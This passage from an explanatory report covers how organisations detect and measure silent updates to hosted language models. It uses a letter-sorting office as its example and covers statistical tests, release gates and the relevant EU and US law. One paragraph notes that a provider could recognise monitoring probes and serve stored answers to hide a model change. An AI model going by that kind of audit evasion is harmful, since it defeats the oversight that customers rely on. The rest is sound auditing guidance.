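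The letter office would have very little time in three days to test a new model on its own letters. Customers who wanted the old Mistral model could still rent a dedicated server for it. Those who accepted the redirect faced another change 27 days later, on 25 February, when Together AI retired the replacement from its shared service.

This is good evidence that B3IT can detect a real replacement, though anyone who read the changelog would have known about it without monitoring. Two more of the eight changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other providers, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, so Chauvin and colleagues suggest that those providers may have made a similar swap. The other five changes have no public explanation, so they are the hardest to confirm, but if they were real, they are also the kind of change for which monitoring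 is most useful.

### What the tests can miss

An endpoint may not support the features a test needs. The log-probability team found that only 23% of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there.

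B3IT found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how extensive the search was. Most of the 131 endpoints were cheap, so the share could be different among the most expensive models. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, including the first token, which the test requires. B3IT also requires a very low temperature, which Anthropic's recent models don't accept. An office that uses one of them may have to compare longer samples of text instead.

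A provider could also recognise the probes, since an hourly request containing only "x" is easy to spot. It could then return a stored answer or keep the old model running for that request alone. Chauvin and colleagues argue that getting caught doing this would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This seems right for most companies, and a provider that announces its redirects has little reason to hide them. Still, the tests are better at finding changes a provider didn't think to mention than changes it is trying to hide.

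An alarm can be correct even if no letter would change piles. A single step of fine-tuning can trigger one, though it would probably leave almost every letter in the same pile. In one case from the log-probability study, the text of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change in how the system converts tokens into text. A larger distance between two versions is only a rough guide to how differently they perform. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama on programming tasks, distance explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores.

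The test can also miss a change that affects the office's letters. If the provider adds a safety filter that blocks letters mentioning suicide, a request containing only "x" won't trigger it, and the test will find nothing. A fault that affects only some requests is also easy to miss. Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, so a check with 15 requests would have included only two or three affected ones on average. The office therefore shouldn't wait for an alarm before it tests its own letters.

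## Measuring whether an organization's own categories have moved

To find out whether an update has moved any of its letters to a different category, the letter office needs a reference set, a fixed collection of its own letters that it runs through each version to compare the labels. Most of the work comes before the update, because the office can collect the old version's labels only while that version still runs.

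### A procedure for a small office

1. Draw 2,000 letters at random from the past year's mail. Add several hundred that are rare but important, such as letters that mention suicide, or borderline, meaning that staff disagree about them or the old version scores them near the threshold.
2. Run every letter through the old version twice, with the instruction and settings in daily use. Store both labels, any scores, the full replies, the model name and the date.
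3. Run every letter through the new version twice.
4. Compare the first labels from each version, letter by letter, and count the moves in each direction.
5. Have two people label the letters that changed, without telling them which version gave which label.

This takes about 10,000 requests, roughly what the office sends in a month. The office should send each letter in its own request, in random order, because letters that share a request can change category together, as the batch of 50 claims did in the study by Mamaev and colleagues.

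The full replies matter because an update can change the form of an answer without changing its substance. Xu and Wu measured a drop of 3.9 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of following instructions, but a drop of 0.04 points when they ignored differences in surface format. If the office's software is built to read a one-word reply and the new version adds an explanation, the software may fail to read a correct label. The office should count unreadable replies separately, since it can fix them without changing the category.

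Cormier and colleagues warn that real cases come to differ from a fixed set over time, and that a team that tests many changes on the same set will eventually see an improvement that is only luck. In *RADE*, a proposal for judging whole AI systems by their costs and risks, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) recommend testing each update on a permanent set and a fresh one. The office could test each update on its existing 2,000 letters and on 500 from the latest month.

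### Testing direction

Suppose 80 of the 2,000 random letters get a different label from the new version. Let $b$ be the number that move into the urgent pile and $c$ the number that move out. If the boundary hasn't shifted, a changed letter is as likely to move one way as the other. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how far the split departs from that:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

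A value above 3.84 occurs by chance about 5% of the time. The formula doesn't include the 1,920 letters that kept their label. *TRIAGE* (2026), a guide to assessing medical AI, describes the same test as a way to compare two classifiers on one dataset.

| | Uneven split | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Letters moved into the urgent pile | 60 | 40 |
| Letters moved out of the urgent pile | 20 | 40 |
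| Churn | 4% | 4% |
| Change in the urgent share | +2 points | 0 |
| McNemar's statistic | 20 | 0 |

The two updates imagined earlier, B and A, would on average produce these splits in a sample of this size. Chance alone would produce a value as high as 20 about eight times in a million, so the uneven split is strong evidence of a boundary shift. The 95% confidence interval for the size of the shift runs from 1.1 to 2.9 points, or about 110 to 290 extra urgent letters a month.

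An office has to check both churn, which is the share of letters that changed category, and McNemar's test, which shows whether more letters moved in one direction than the other. If an update moves 4% of the letters and the changes split evenly between the two directions, McNemar's statistic is zero. An office that relied on that test alone would approve the update, even though 400 people a month would be treated differently. An office that looked only at churn couldn't distinguish this update from one that moved just as many letters but mostly in one direction.

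### Testing churn against the noise floor

McNemar's test needs no correction for run-to-run noise, because noise in an unchanged model is equally likely to move a letter in either direction. Churn does need a correction, because noise adds to the number of changes. Suppose that in the even case, rerunning either version changes the category of 30 letters. Subtracting these from the 80 changes leaves 50 letters, or 2.5% of the sample.

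The office can check whether these 50 are a fluke by using all four labels for each letter, two from each version. If the versions behave identically, any two of the four labels are equally likely to have come from the old version. Among letters with two urgent labels and two routine ones, both urgent labels would then come from the same version about a third of the time. Suppose there are 65 such letters, and both urgent labels come from the same version in 55 of them. Chance would give about 22, so the update has clearly changed how the model sorts letters, even though the piles are the same size as before.

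Four labels are too few to establish whether the update changed how the model labels one particular letter. Xu and Wu note that a single answer from each version can never show a statistically significant change on one question. Even if the update completely reverses the label of the tenant's letter, the office needs at least four runs of each version, or eight labels in total, to show the change at the 5% level.

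### More than two categories

With three or more categories, the office can compare the moves between each pair. If $n_{ij}$ letters move from category $i$ to category $j$, Bowker's test adds up McNemar's formula over all the pairs:

$$B=\sum_{i<j}\frac{(n_{ij}-n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij}+n_{ji}}$$

*Visualization for Departures from Symmetry with the Power-Divergence-Type Measure* presents Bowker's test of symmetry as the generalization of McNemar's test. For three categories, a test statistic above 7.81 is significant at the 5% level.

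Suppose the office sorts letters by department, and an update moves 30 letters from pensions to housing, 30 from housing to disability and 30 from disability to pensions. Each department receives as many letters as before, so the monthly totals don't reveal the change, but Bowker's statistic is 90.

### Subgroups and small numbers

Opposite shifts, such as the earlier ones in letters about evictions and medicines, cancel out in the overall test. The office should therefore repeat the count for each subject and, where it has the information, for each group of writers. Abbas and colleagues argue that a limit on serious failures should hold for every affected group, because a system can meet it on average while one group fares much worse.

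Groups often contain only a few changed letters, and the usual formula is unreliable for small counts. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) that a version called the mid-p test performs well. It uses the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, but gives the observed split half weight. If seven eviction letters move out of the urgent pile and one moves in, the exact test gives a probability of 7.0% and the mid-p test gives 3.9%.

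Testing many groups creates false alarms. With 20 subjects and no real change, the office has up to a 64% chance of at least one result below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Xu and Wu used for their questions, limits this. The office ranks its $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)}\le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}$$

It then treats the results up to that rank as real, and on average no more than about 5% of such findings will be false. With 20 subjects, a lone result of 3.9% wouldn't pass. The office could still read the eight eviction letters, which would take a few minutes.

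### What zero changes can rule out

If the office runs 300 letters about suicide through both versions and none changes pile, the true rate of change may still be above zero. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no changes is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. For $n$ letters with no changes, the limit is about $3/n$, so 30 letters rule out only rates above about 10%, and ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 letters.

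An office with only a few such letters a year can't collect 300 of them. Staff could write some, but invented letters may be easier to classify than real ones, so a clean result on them would be less reassuring.

### Correcting for the extra letters

The extra borderline letters help the office study the cases most likely to move, but they distort the totals. Suppose a fifth of the mail is borderline, and the office adds 600 borderline letters to the 2,000 random ones:

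| | Share of the mail | Letters tested | Letters changed | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 20% | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Other | 80% | 1,600 | 20 | 1.25% |
| All, uncorrected | | 2,600 | 170 | 6.5% |

To correct the total, the office weights each group's churn $C_g$ by its share of the mail, $w_g$:

$$C=\sum_g w_g C_g=0.2\times 15\%+0.8\times 1.25\%=4\%$$

Extra letters can also make the boundary appear to shift when it hasn't. If the office adds only letters that the old version scored just above the threshold, any that change category must leave the urgent pile. The simplest safeguard is to apply McNemar's test only to the random letters and use the extra ones to study the group they came from. The office should also choose the borderline letters before it sees any of the new version's labels.

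### Labelling only the differences

Staff now have to judge only the 80 disputed letters instead of all 2,000. Suppose they agree with 42 of the 60 moves into the urgent pile and 8 of the 20 moves out. The new version is then right on 50 of the disputed letters and the old one on 30. McNemar's formula also applies here and gives 5, so the one-percentage-point gain in accuracy is probably real. On balance, the urgent pile now has 30 more urgent letters and 10 more false alarms.

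This shortcut can't reveal errors that both versions make. If both wrongly file a certain kind of eviction letter as routine, those letters never appear among the differences. The office should occasionally have someone label a random sample of the letters that both versions classified the same way as well.

An organization with thousands of differences to judge may want another AI model to do it. Verint, a company that sells customer-service software, used an AI judge when Claude 3 Haiku was approaching retirement, after first checking the judge against people. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) estimated that on Verint's own test questions, the judge accepted 90.5% of the answers that people considered right, but also 37.5% of those they considered wrong.

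If $a$ is a model's true accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts, then the judge reports

$$r=ta+f(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{old}}=\frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}}{t-f}$$

With Verint's figures, the judge shrinks every real difference by nearly half, so a reported gain of 5 points means a true gain of about 9. This assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with both models. Casey and colleagues had hand-labelled only 55 of these answers, so they used a Bayesian method that includes the uncertainty about $t$ and $f$ in the result. For the model they chose as the main replacement, the estimated gain was 9.8 points, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2.

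### MASA: spending a limited number of queries

Running two thousand letters through a model costs little, but a large audit of a service that charges for each request may be expensive. In their study of speech, sentiment and emotion services, Chen and colleagues proposed a sampling method called MASA, which reduces the number of requests by concentrating them where the labels are least certain. To use it, the auditor needs a large labelled collection and the old version's confusion matrix.

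MASA first divides the collection into groups by true label and difficulty. A cheap model's confidence is good enough as a measure of difficulty. Each group $g$ has an uncertainty score:

$$\sigma_g^2=1-\sum_j P(\text{label }j\mid g)^2$$

A group's score is the chance that two cases drawn from it get different labels. If the service gives every case in a group the same label, the score is zero and a couple of requests are enough. Chen and colleagues prove that the best number of requests for a group is proportional to $p_g\sigma_g$, where $p_g$ is the group's share of the collection.

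Suppose 80% of the letters are easy, and the model gives 99% of them the same label. The other 20% are hard, and the model splits them 60 to 40 between two labels. The hard letters should then get about 55% of the requests.

The auditor doesn't know the uncertainty scores in advance, so MASA estimates them as it goes. It sends two cases from each group, then repeatedly picks the group with the largest value of

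$$\frac{p_g}{N_g}\left(\hat\sigma_g+\sqrt[4]{\frac{a}{N_g}}\right)$$

where $N_g$ is the number of requests already spent on the group, $\hat\sigma_g$ is the current estimate and $a$ is a constant. The last term favours groups that MASA has barely tested, in case an early estimate was too low. At the end, MASA weights each group by its share of the collection, so the extra requests for hard cases don't distort the result.

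Chen and colleagues tested MASA on the 12 combinations of service and dataset where accuracy had changed by more than 1%. To estimate the change in the confusion matrix to within 1% with 95% confidence, MASA needed between 51% and 94% fewer requests than random sampling. It needed about 10,300 requests instead of 20,800 for Amazon's service on film reviews, and about 1,100 instead of 18,500 for Google's on a large collection of spoken digits.

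A small office would gain little from MASA because it saves cheap requests but needs expensive labels. It also can't measure churn, because if one urgent letter leaves the urgent pile and another enters it, the confusion matrix stays the same.

### Predicting which letters will go wrong

If the office could predict which letters the old version gets right but the new one will get wrong, it could keep the old version for those and use the new one for the rest. Sheng and Lu tested this idea in August 2026 on six pairs of old and new open models. Five were ordinary updates, and the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was a much bigger change. Some of the signals they used to predict these errors measure one model's uncertainty, for example through its confidence in its answer. Others measure how much the two versions differ on the same case, either in the probabilities they give to an answer or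 in their internal states.

No signal was best on every kind of task. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence worked best. On a broad test, it ranked a newly wrong answer as riskier than one that stayed correct 82% to 85% of the time. But that figure covers only questions the old model had answered correctly, and an office doesn't know which of its letters the old model got right. Across all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. On hard maths and programming, comparing the two versions' probabilities for an answer helped more often. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

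Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model in three examples. The better signal caught 40% of the negative flips on school maths and about 30% on each of two programming tests. Only one programming test showed a clear net gain of 1.8 points, about three problems out of 164. On the other two tests, going back to the old model lost about as many correct answers as it recovered. Sheng and Lu also picked the signals after seeing the results, so an office that had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

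An office that rents its model can't compute most of these signals because they require access to the model's internals. If it can still run both versions, it can simply compare their labels on the same letters to find every one the update reclassified.

### Side-by-side running and staged release

The reference set contains old mail, so to see how an update handles today's letters, the office can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks. Both label every incoming letter, but staff act only on the old version's labels. The test doesn't delay any letters, but the office pays for twice as many requests.

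In a staged release, the office sends a small share of its letters, perhaps 5%, to the new version, acts on the results, and raises the share if nothing goes wrong. This shows how staff respond to the new labels and whether the queues stay manageable, which running the two versions side by side can't. Because chance determines which version sorts a letter, two tenants with the same problem may get different treatment on the same day.

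Detecting a boundary shift takes many more letters in a staged release, where the two versions sort different mail, than in a side-by-side run, where both sort the same mail. Suppose an update raises the share of letters marked urgent from 10% to 12%, with 4% of letters changing category. For an 80% chance of detecting this, the office needs about 780 letters if both versions read the same ones, or about 3,800 per version if they read different ones. It therefore makes sense to run the versions side by side first and release the new one in stages afterwards.

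### Release gates

A release gate is a set of limits that a new version must meet before an organization uses it. In April 2026, Chishti and colleagues proposed one for language models. The organization lists the model's requirements in a "production contract" and groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. If any group misses its limit, the gate blocks the update until someone reviews it, even if the average result is good. Their example gate for a programming assistant requires more than 95% of the database code to pass its tests, all structured output to have the right format, and no security violations.

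In a small trial of the idea, Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts, gave them to seven Claude models through the ordinary web page, and ran each prompt three to five times by hand. Some models broke format rules that others had followed. One piece of code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one test the next day. They take this as a hint of a silent change, but with so few runs it could easily be noise. They acknowledge setting their limits by intuition.

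The letter office's gate might look like this:

| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Letters mentioning suicide that the new version files as routine | None in 300 |
| Net change in the urgent share | 1 point |
| Churn beyond the noise floor | 2 points |
| Replies the software can't read | None in 2,000 |

Both updates in the worked example would fail, one for its net change and the other for its churn. The office can check whether the limits are sensible by putting a fresh run of the current version through the same gate. If that version often fails, the gate is too strict and staff will soon learn to ignore it.

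The office can hold back an update until it passes these tests only if the office controls when the update happens. If the provider redirects requests to the new version with a few days' notice, the office may have to run the tests after that version has started sorting its mail.

### Choosing what to do

The office can accept the new version if staff judge most of the changes to be improvements and no group does badly. The new version's labels then become the baseline for the next comparison, but the office should keep the original labels too. Five updates that each raise the urgent share by 0.8 points would all pass a one-point limit, but together they would raise it by four points.

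If the new version applies an instruction too strictly or too loosely, the office can rewrite the instruction. An instruction that suited the old version may not suit the new one. The update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini sharply lowered agreement with human grades under Yu and colleagues' simple prompt, but under their rubric it raised agreement from 39% to 45% on one collection.

Rewriting a prompt doesn't always help, though. Casey and colleagues tried five rewritten prompts on one of their replacement models, some written by hand and others by software, and none was clearly better than the original on both of their test sets. One raised accuracy by 8 points on the company's own questions but made almost no difference on a public set. The office should therefore test a rewritten instruction on letters that nobody looked at while writing it.

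If the model returns scores, moving the threshold is quicker. The office can use the stored scores and some labelled letters to find the threshold at which the new version catches as many urgent letters as the old one did. As with the essay marks, this works fully only if the scores have shifted uniformly.

The office can also stay on the old version until its retirement date. This is sensible when the tests show a problem that someone is working on.

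Finally, an organization can choose another model. Verint started with 11 candidates. It dropped two that couldn't keep to the required output format, three that weren't clearly more accurate than the old model, and one that was too slow. It chose two of the remaining five, one for most uses and another for customers who needed to process files. Verint used the old model as the standard throughout, so it had to finish these comparisons while it could still run that model.

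### After the old version has gone

Many software projects switch models too late for that. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the 3,933 candidate changes, 72% came after the shutdown date. Two people checked a sample of 300 and found that many, especially the early ones, weren't real replacements. Weighting the results to account for this raised the estimate to 82%.

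Longer notice seemed to help. The share of late changes was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI interface with a year's notice, although the extra work of replacing that interface may have forced people to plan. Late changes did not necessarily follow a failure, since some projects may have stopped using the model earlier. Developers mentioned a test suite in the descriptions of only 4.5% of all the matched changes. They may test without saying so, but it seems likely that many swapped models without comparing them.

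Retiring a model can also silently reclassify cases. In one project Kim found, the software responded to the retired model's error message with a fixed answer, so it identified every dog as a golden retriever. If the letter office's software files a letter as routine whenever the model fails to reply, every urgent letter will go to the routine pile once the model is retired.

If the office kept a reference set and two runs of the old version, it can still do the full comparison at any time. But it can't get the old version's label for a new letter, go back to the old version for risky cases, or check whether a strange old label was a one-off.

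An office without a reference set may still have last year's letters and the labels they received on arrival. It can run those letters through the new version with the old instruction and count how many labels change in each direction. Because it has only one old label per letter, it must use the new version's noise floor as a rough estimate of the old version's. It should also leave out letters from any period when the instruction or the threshold was different.

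If the office kept the labels but not the letters, it can compare only the size of the urgent pile before and after the update, and a change in the mail could explain any difference. If it kept neither, staff can label a new sample to measure how well the new version sorts letters today, but they can't find out whose letters changed piles.

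## What laws and regulators require when a model changes

The letter office would build its reference set by choice. The main European and American rules on changes to AI models concern safety, accuracy or financial risk, and none of them measures a change by how many cases move to another category. They also differ in who has to tell whom:

| Rules | What counts as a change | Who must tell whom | Would they catch a silent shift? |
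|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose | The provider reassesses the system and reports serious incidents to national authorities | Only if the shift breaks a requirement, such as a declared level of accuracy |
| US medical device law | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer applies to the regulator first, unless an approved plan covers the change | Often, if the plan limits each kind of error |
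| US bank guidance | Each bank decides | Nobody has to report | Only if the bank looks for it |
| EU data-protection law | A change in the risk to people | The organization reviews its own assessment | Rarely |
| US credit rules | No test for model changes | The lender gives a rejected applicant its reasons | No |
| California's frontier-AI law | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer publishes a report | No |

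### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess who is eligible for public benefits. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble says that late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance harder than expected. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will apply from 2 December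 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities must comply by a final deadline. Replacing the model could end this exemption, which gives a company a reason to call the update minor.

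#### Substantial modification

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the Act treats a system as new, and requires a new assessment, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

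The Act's preamble is a little broader. *Recital 128*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. If a new operating system can count, a new language model probably can too.

CERRE gives an example close to the letter office's problem. A retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants, and the vendor later replaces the language model inside it with a newer version, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. CERRE concludes that this may be a substantial modification, depending on whether the vendor's first assessment anticipated such an update.

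An update that leaves accuracy unchanged is harder to classify. The Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions they give to deployers. Suppose the letter office's sorting tool were a high-risk system with a declared accuracy of 95%. The stricter version in the earlier example would still match that declaration. But if the provider had also declared that the tool catches 75% of urgent letters, the update would make that figure wrong, because the tool would now catch only 65%.

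In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that they should cover changes in a system's outputs that significantly affect its performance, bias or robustness, with numerical thresholds where feasible. It also lists the places where such changes occur, including the model, the system prompt, the filters and the arrangements for human oversight. (Microsoft was among the companies that supported or advised the series in which the paper appeared.)

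#### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the first one. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act explicitly excludes such predetermined changes from substantial modifications. CERRE observes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to write the first assessment. A provider can't describe how a future model will apply the label "urgent", but it could commit to limits, for example that no update will lower the share of urgent letters caught by more than one percentage point. A plan that only mentioned replacing the model from time to time would give deployers almost no protection.

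Even a well-planned update can reclassify cases in somebody else's system. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second vendor's system uses that score to set the sensitivity of its alarms when it monitors patients on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now corresponds to a different kind of patient, so the ward system may raise its alarms too late or too often, although it hasn't changed. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

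Providers also test new versions by sending a random share of users' requests to them. The Act exempts research and development before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It sets a procedure for such tests of high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. It is therefore unclear which rules apply when a provider tests an update on a tenth of its customers' requests.

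#### What deployers and authorities learn

Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider's instructions to deployers must describe any changes it has planned in advance and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates. The provider must also monitor the system after sale. Deployers must monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about problems. The logs could show where the system sent each letter, but six months may be too short for a complaint about a letter from last year.

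Providers must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an update delayed a suicidal person's letter and that person died, the death might qualify, but someone would first have to suspect that the update contributed. If an update made a few hundred tenants each wait an extra week, probably no one would report it.

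An authority that does investigate may struggle to establish which version was responsible. Ristea and Mavroudis point to reports in late December 2025 that Grok, xAI's AI model, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under another law, the Digital Services Act, and US state attorneys general demanded corrections. Ristea and Mavroudis say it remains unclear which version produced the images and which later fixed the problem.

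### Medical software and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving updates in advance. Many medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The manufacturer needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

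In 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, allowing manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a list of specific modifications, a protocol for developing and testing each one with criteria it must meet, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. It also recommends that manufacturers tell users what they have changed.

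Whether a plan catches a boundary shift depends on its criteria. In the heart-patient study by Shi and colleagues, the first and last versions of GPT-4 both agreed with experts just over 87% of the time, but the last version found less than 92% of real events. It would have passed a plan that required only 87% overall agreement, but failed one that also required the model to find 95% of real events.

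A plan works only if the manufacturer controls the update. A company that builds its device on a rented model can't test a change it doesn't know about, so a plan to test such changes would be of little use unless the provider had agreed to keep the model fixed or give notice. Zhou warns that a provider's update can undermine the validated performance of regulated software, and that a significant shift in behaviour may require reassessment or notice to the regulator.

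Manufacturers and hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But staff who see a patient waiting too long may blame a busy ward rather than the device, so the harm could go unreported, as with incidents under the AI Act. None of these device rules would apply to the letter office, because software that sorts ordinary correspondence is not a medical device.

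### US bank supervisors

From 2011, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which said that they should validate material changes to their models. It also said that banks should expect vendors to monitor the performance of their own models and disclose the results to clients. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

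The new guidance is looser in several ways. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, also notes that the guidance streamlines what supervisors expect when banks validate vendors' models.

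The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank replaces a logistic regression that flags suspicious payments with a large language model given a written instruction, the guidance no longer applies, even though a provider can now change the model from outside the bank.

For models covered by its guidance, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to validate vendors' products and keep checking that they remain accurate and fit for purpose. A bank that followed this advice might well notice a large shift. But the Federal Reserve describes monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs well as products, clients, data or markets change, and doesn't mention vendor updates in that description. It recognises elsewhere that the frequency and scope of changes to a model affect how often a bank should validate it.

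The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. This can show that a fraud model has begun to miss more fraud. It is less useful for finding honest customers whom a stricter version has blocked, because a blocked payment has no outcome to compare.

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners. It uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", and is aimed mostly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out.

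Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may consider. A bank may reassess each use of AI when a material change occurs, adapt its checks to models that a third party continuously updates, and include significant changes in its internal reports. It may also monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. These suggestions fit the problem of silent reclassification better than anything in the April guidance, but all are optional, and a bank can't reassess after a change unless it knows the change happened.

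### Rules that give people reasons for a decision

A person who receives an unfavourable decision may be entitled to an explanation even if no regulator knows about the update. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organization relies on a high-risk system to make a decision with such effects, even if a person was involved. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

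Neither law expressly requires the explanation to mention that the model has changed. Someone could argue that an explanation of the logic is incomplete if the same application would have succeeded a month earlier. But an organization could accurately describe how the current version treated the case without mentioning the old one.

The GDPR also requires organizations to assess the risks before they process personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights, and to review that assessment when the risk changes. A stricter model that rejects more people from one group could be such a change. Because the duty falls on the organization that uses the model, this is one of the few rules that could lead an institution to examine its own categories after an update. The review is internal, though, and in most cases nobody outside the organization would see the result.

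In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. A lender that changes its model must therefore make sure that its explanations still match the factors the model uses.

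Suppose a lender updates its model, and the new version rejects an applicant whom the old one would have approved, because she has had her job for only eight months. The lender must give her short employment as the reason, which may help her reapply. It doesn't have to tell her that the old version gave this factor less weight, so she may not learn that the update decided the result.

Regulation B can make a change more visible to existing customers. If a bank reassesses its cardholders with a new version of its model and worsens the terms of some accounts, it generally has to notify those customers, unless the change affects substantially all accounts of that type. A sudden rise in these notices would suggest that something had changed. Lenders that want to use an applicant's age in a credit-scoring system must also revalidate the system periodically. The test is whether it still predicts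 repayment, but two versions can predict repayment equally well while rejecting different people.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law requires a justification only for changes to a large developer's safety framework, the document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risks. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the law more broadly, as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system.

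A major new version will usually come with a public report, which must include details such as the model's release date and intended uses. The report doesn't have to say how the new version classifies cases compared with the old one. A smaller update may not require a report, and the law doesn't define "substantially modified".

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law is designed for catastrophes, meaning events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A new model version that classifies more tenants' letters as routine falls far below that threshold.

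New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and also concern severe risks from the largest developers. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor might notice that a developer keeps poor records of its updates, but neither law is designed to protect a customer whose model sorts cases differently after an update.

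### What contracts promise

A contract could protect a customer better, since the provider can agree to things that no law requires. The strongest published promises come from Anthropic and Microsoft, which both state that a named version's weights stay fixed. These promises appear in technical documentation, so a customer that relies on them should check whether its contract makes them binding.

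Providers' standard terms generally supply the service "as is" and leave customers to judge whether the output suits their purposes. When providers do promise a level of service, the promise usually covers availability or speed, so a provider could meet it even if every label the model returned were wrong.

European data-protection law does require providers to announce one type of change. A company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf under a general authorisation must warn the customer before it adds or replaces a subcontractor, so that the customer can object. Under this rule, the letter office's provider would have to tell the office before hiring a new company to store the letters, but not before replacing the model that reads them.

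A large bank or ministry may be able to negotiate notice of updates and time to test them, but a small office will probably have to accept the standard terms. From December 2027, the AI Act will help some customers by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Notice of model updates would be a natural term to include, though the Act doesn't list it explicitly.

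### An update at the letter office

Suppose the provider points the office's alias to a stricter version of the model and announces it in a changelog that nobody at the office reads. The number of letters marked urgent falls from 1,000 a month to 800.

Under the AI Act, the company behind the endpoint is the provider of a general-purpose model. The office may be both the provider and the deployer of the sorting tool, because it wrote the instruction and built the tool for its own use. The tool probably isn't high-risk, because it only affects the order in which people read letters. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, but not those that profile individuals. If the tool isn't high-risk, the office will have no duty under the high-risk rules to reassess it, even after December 2027.

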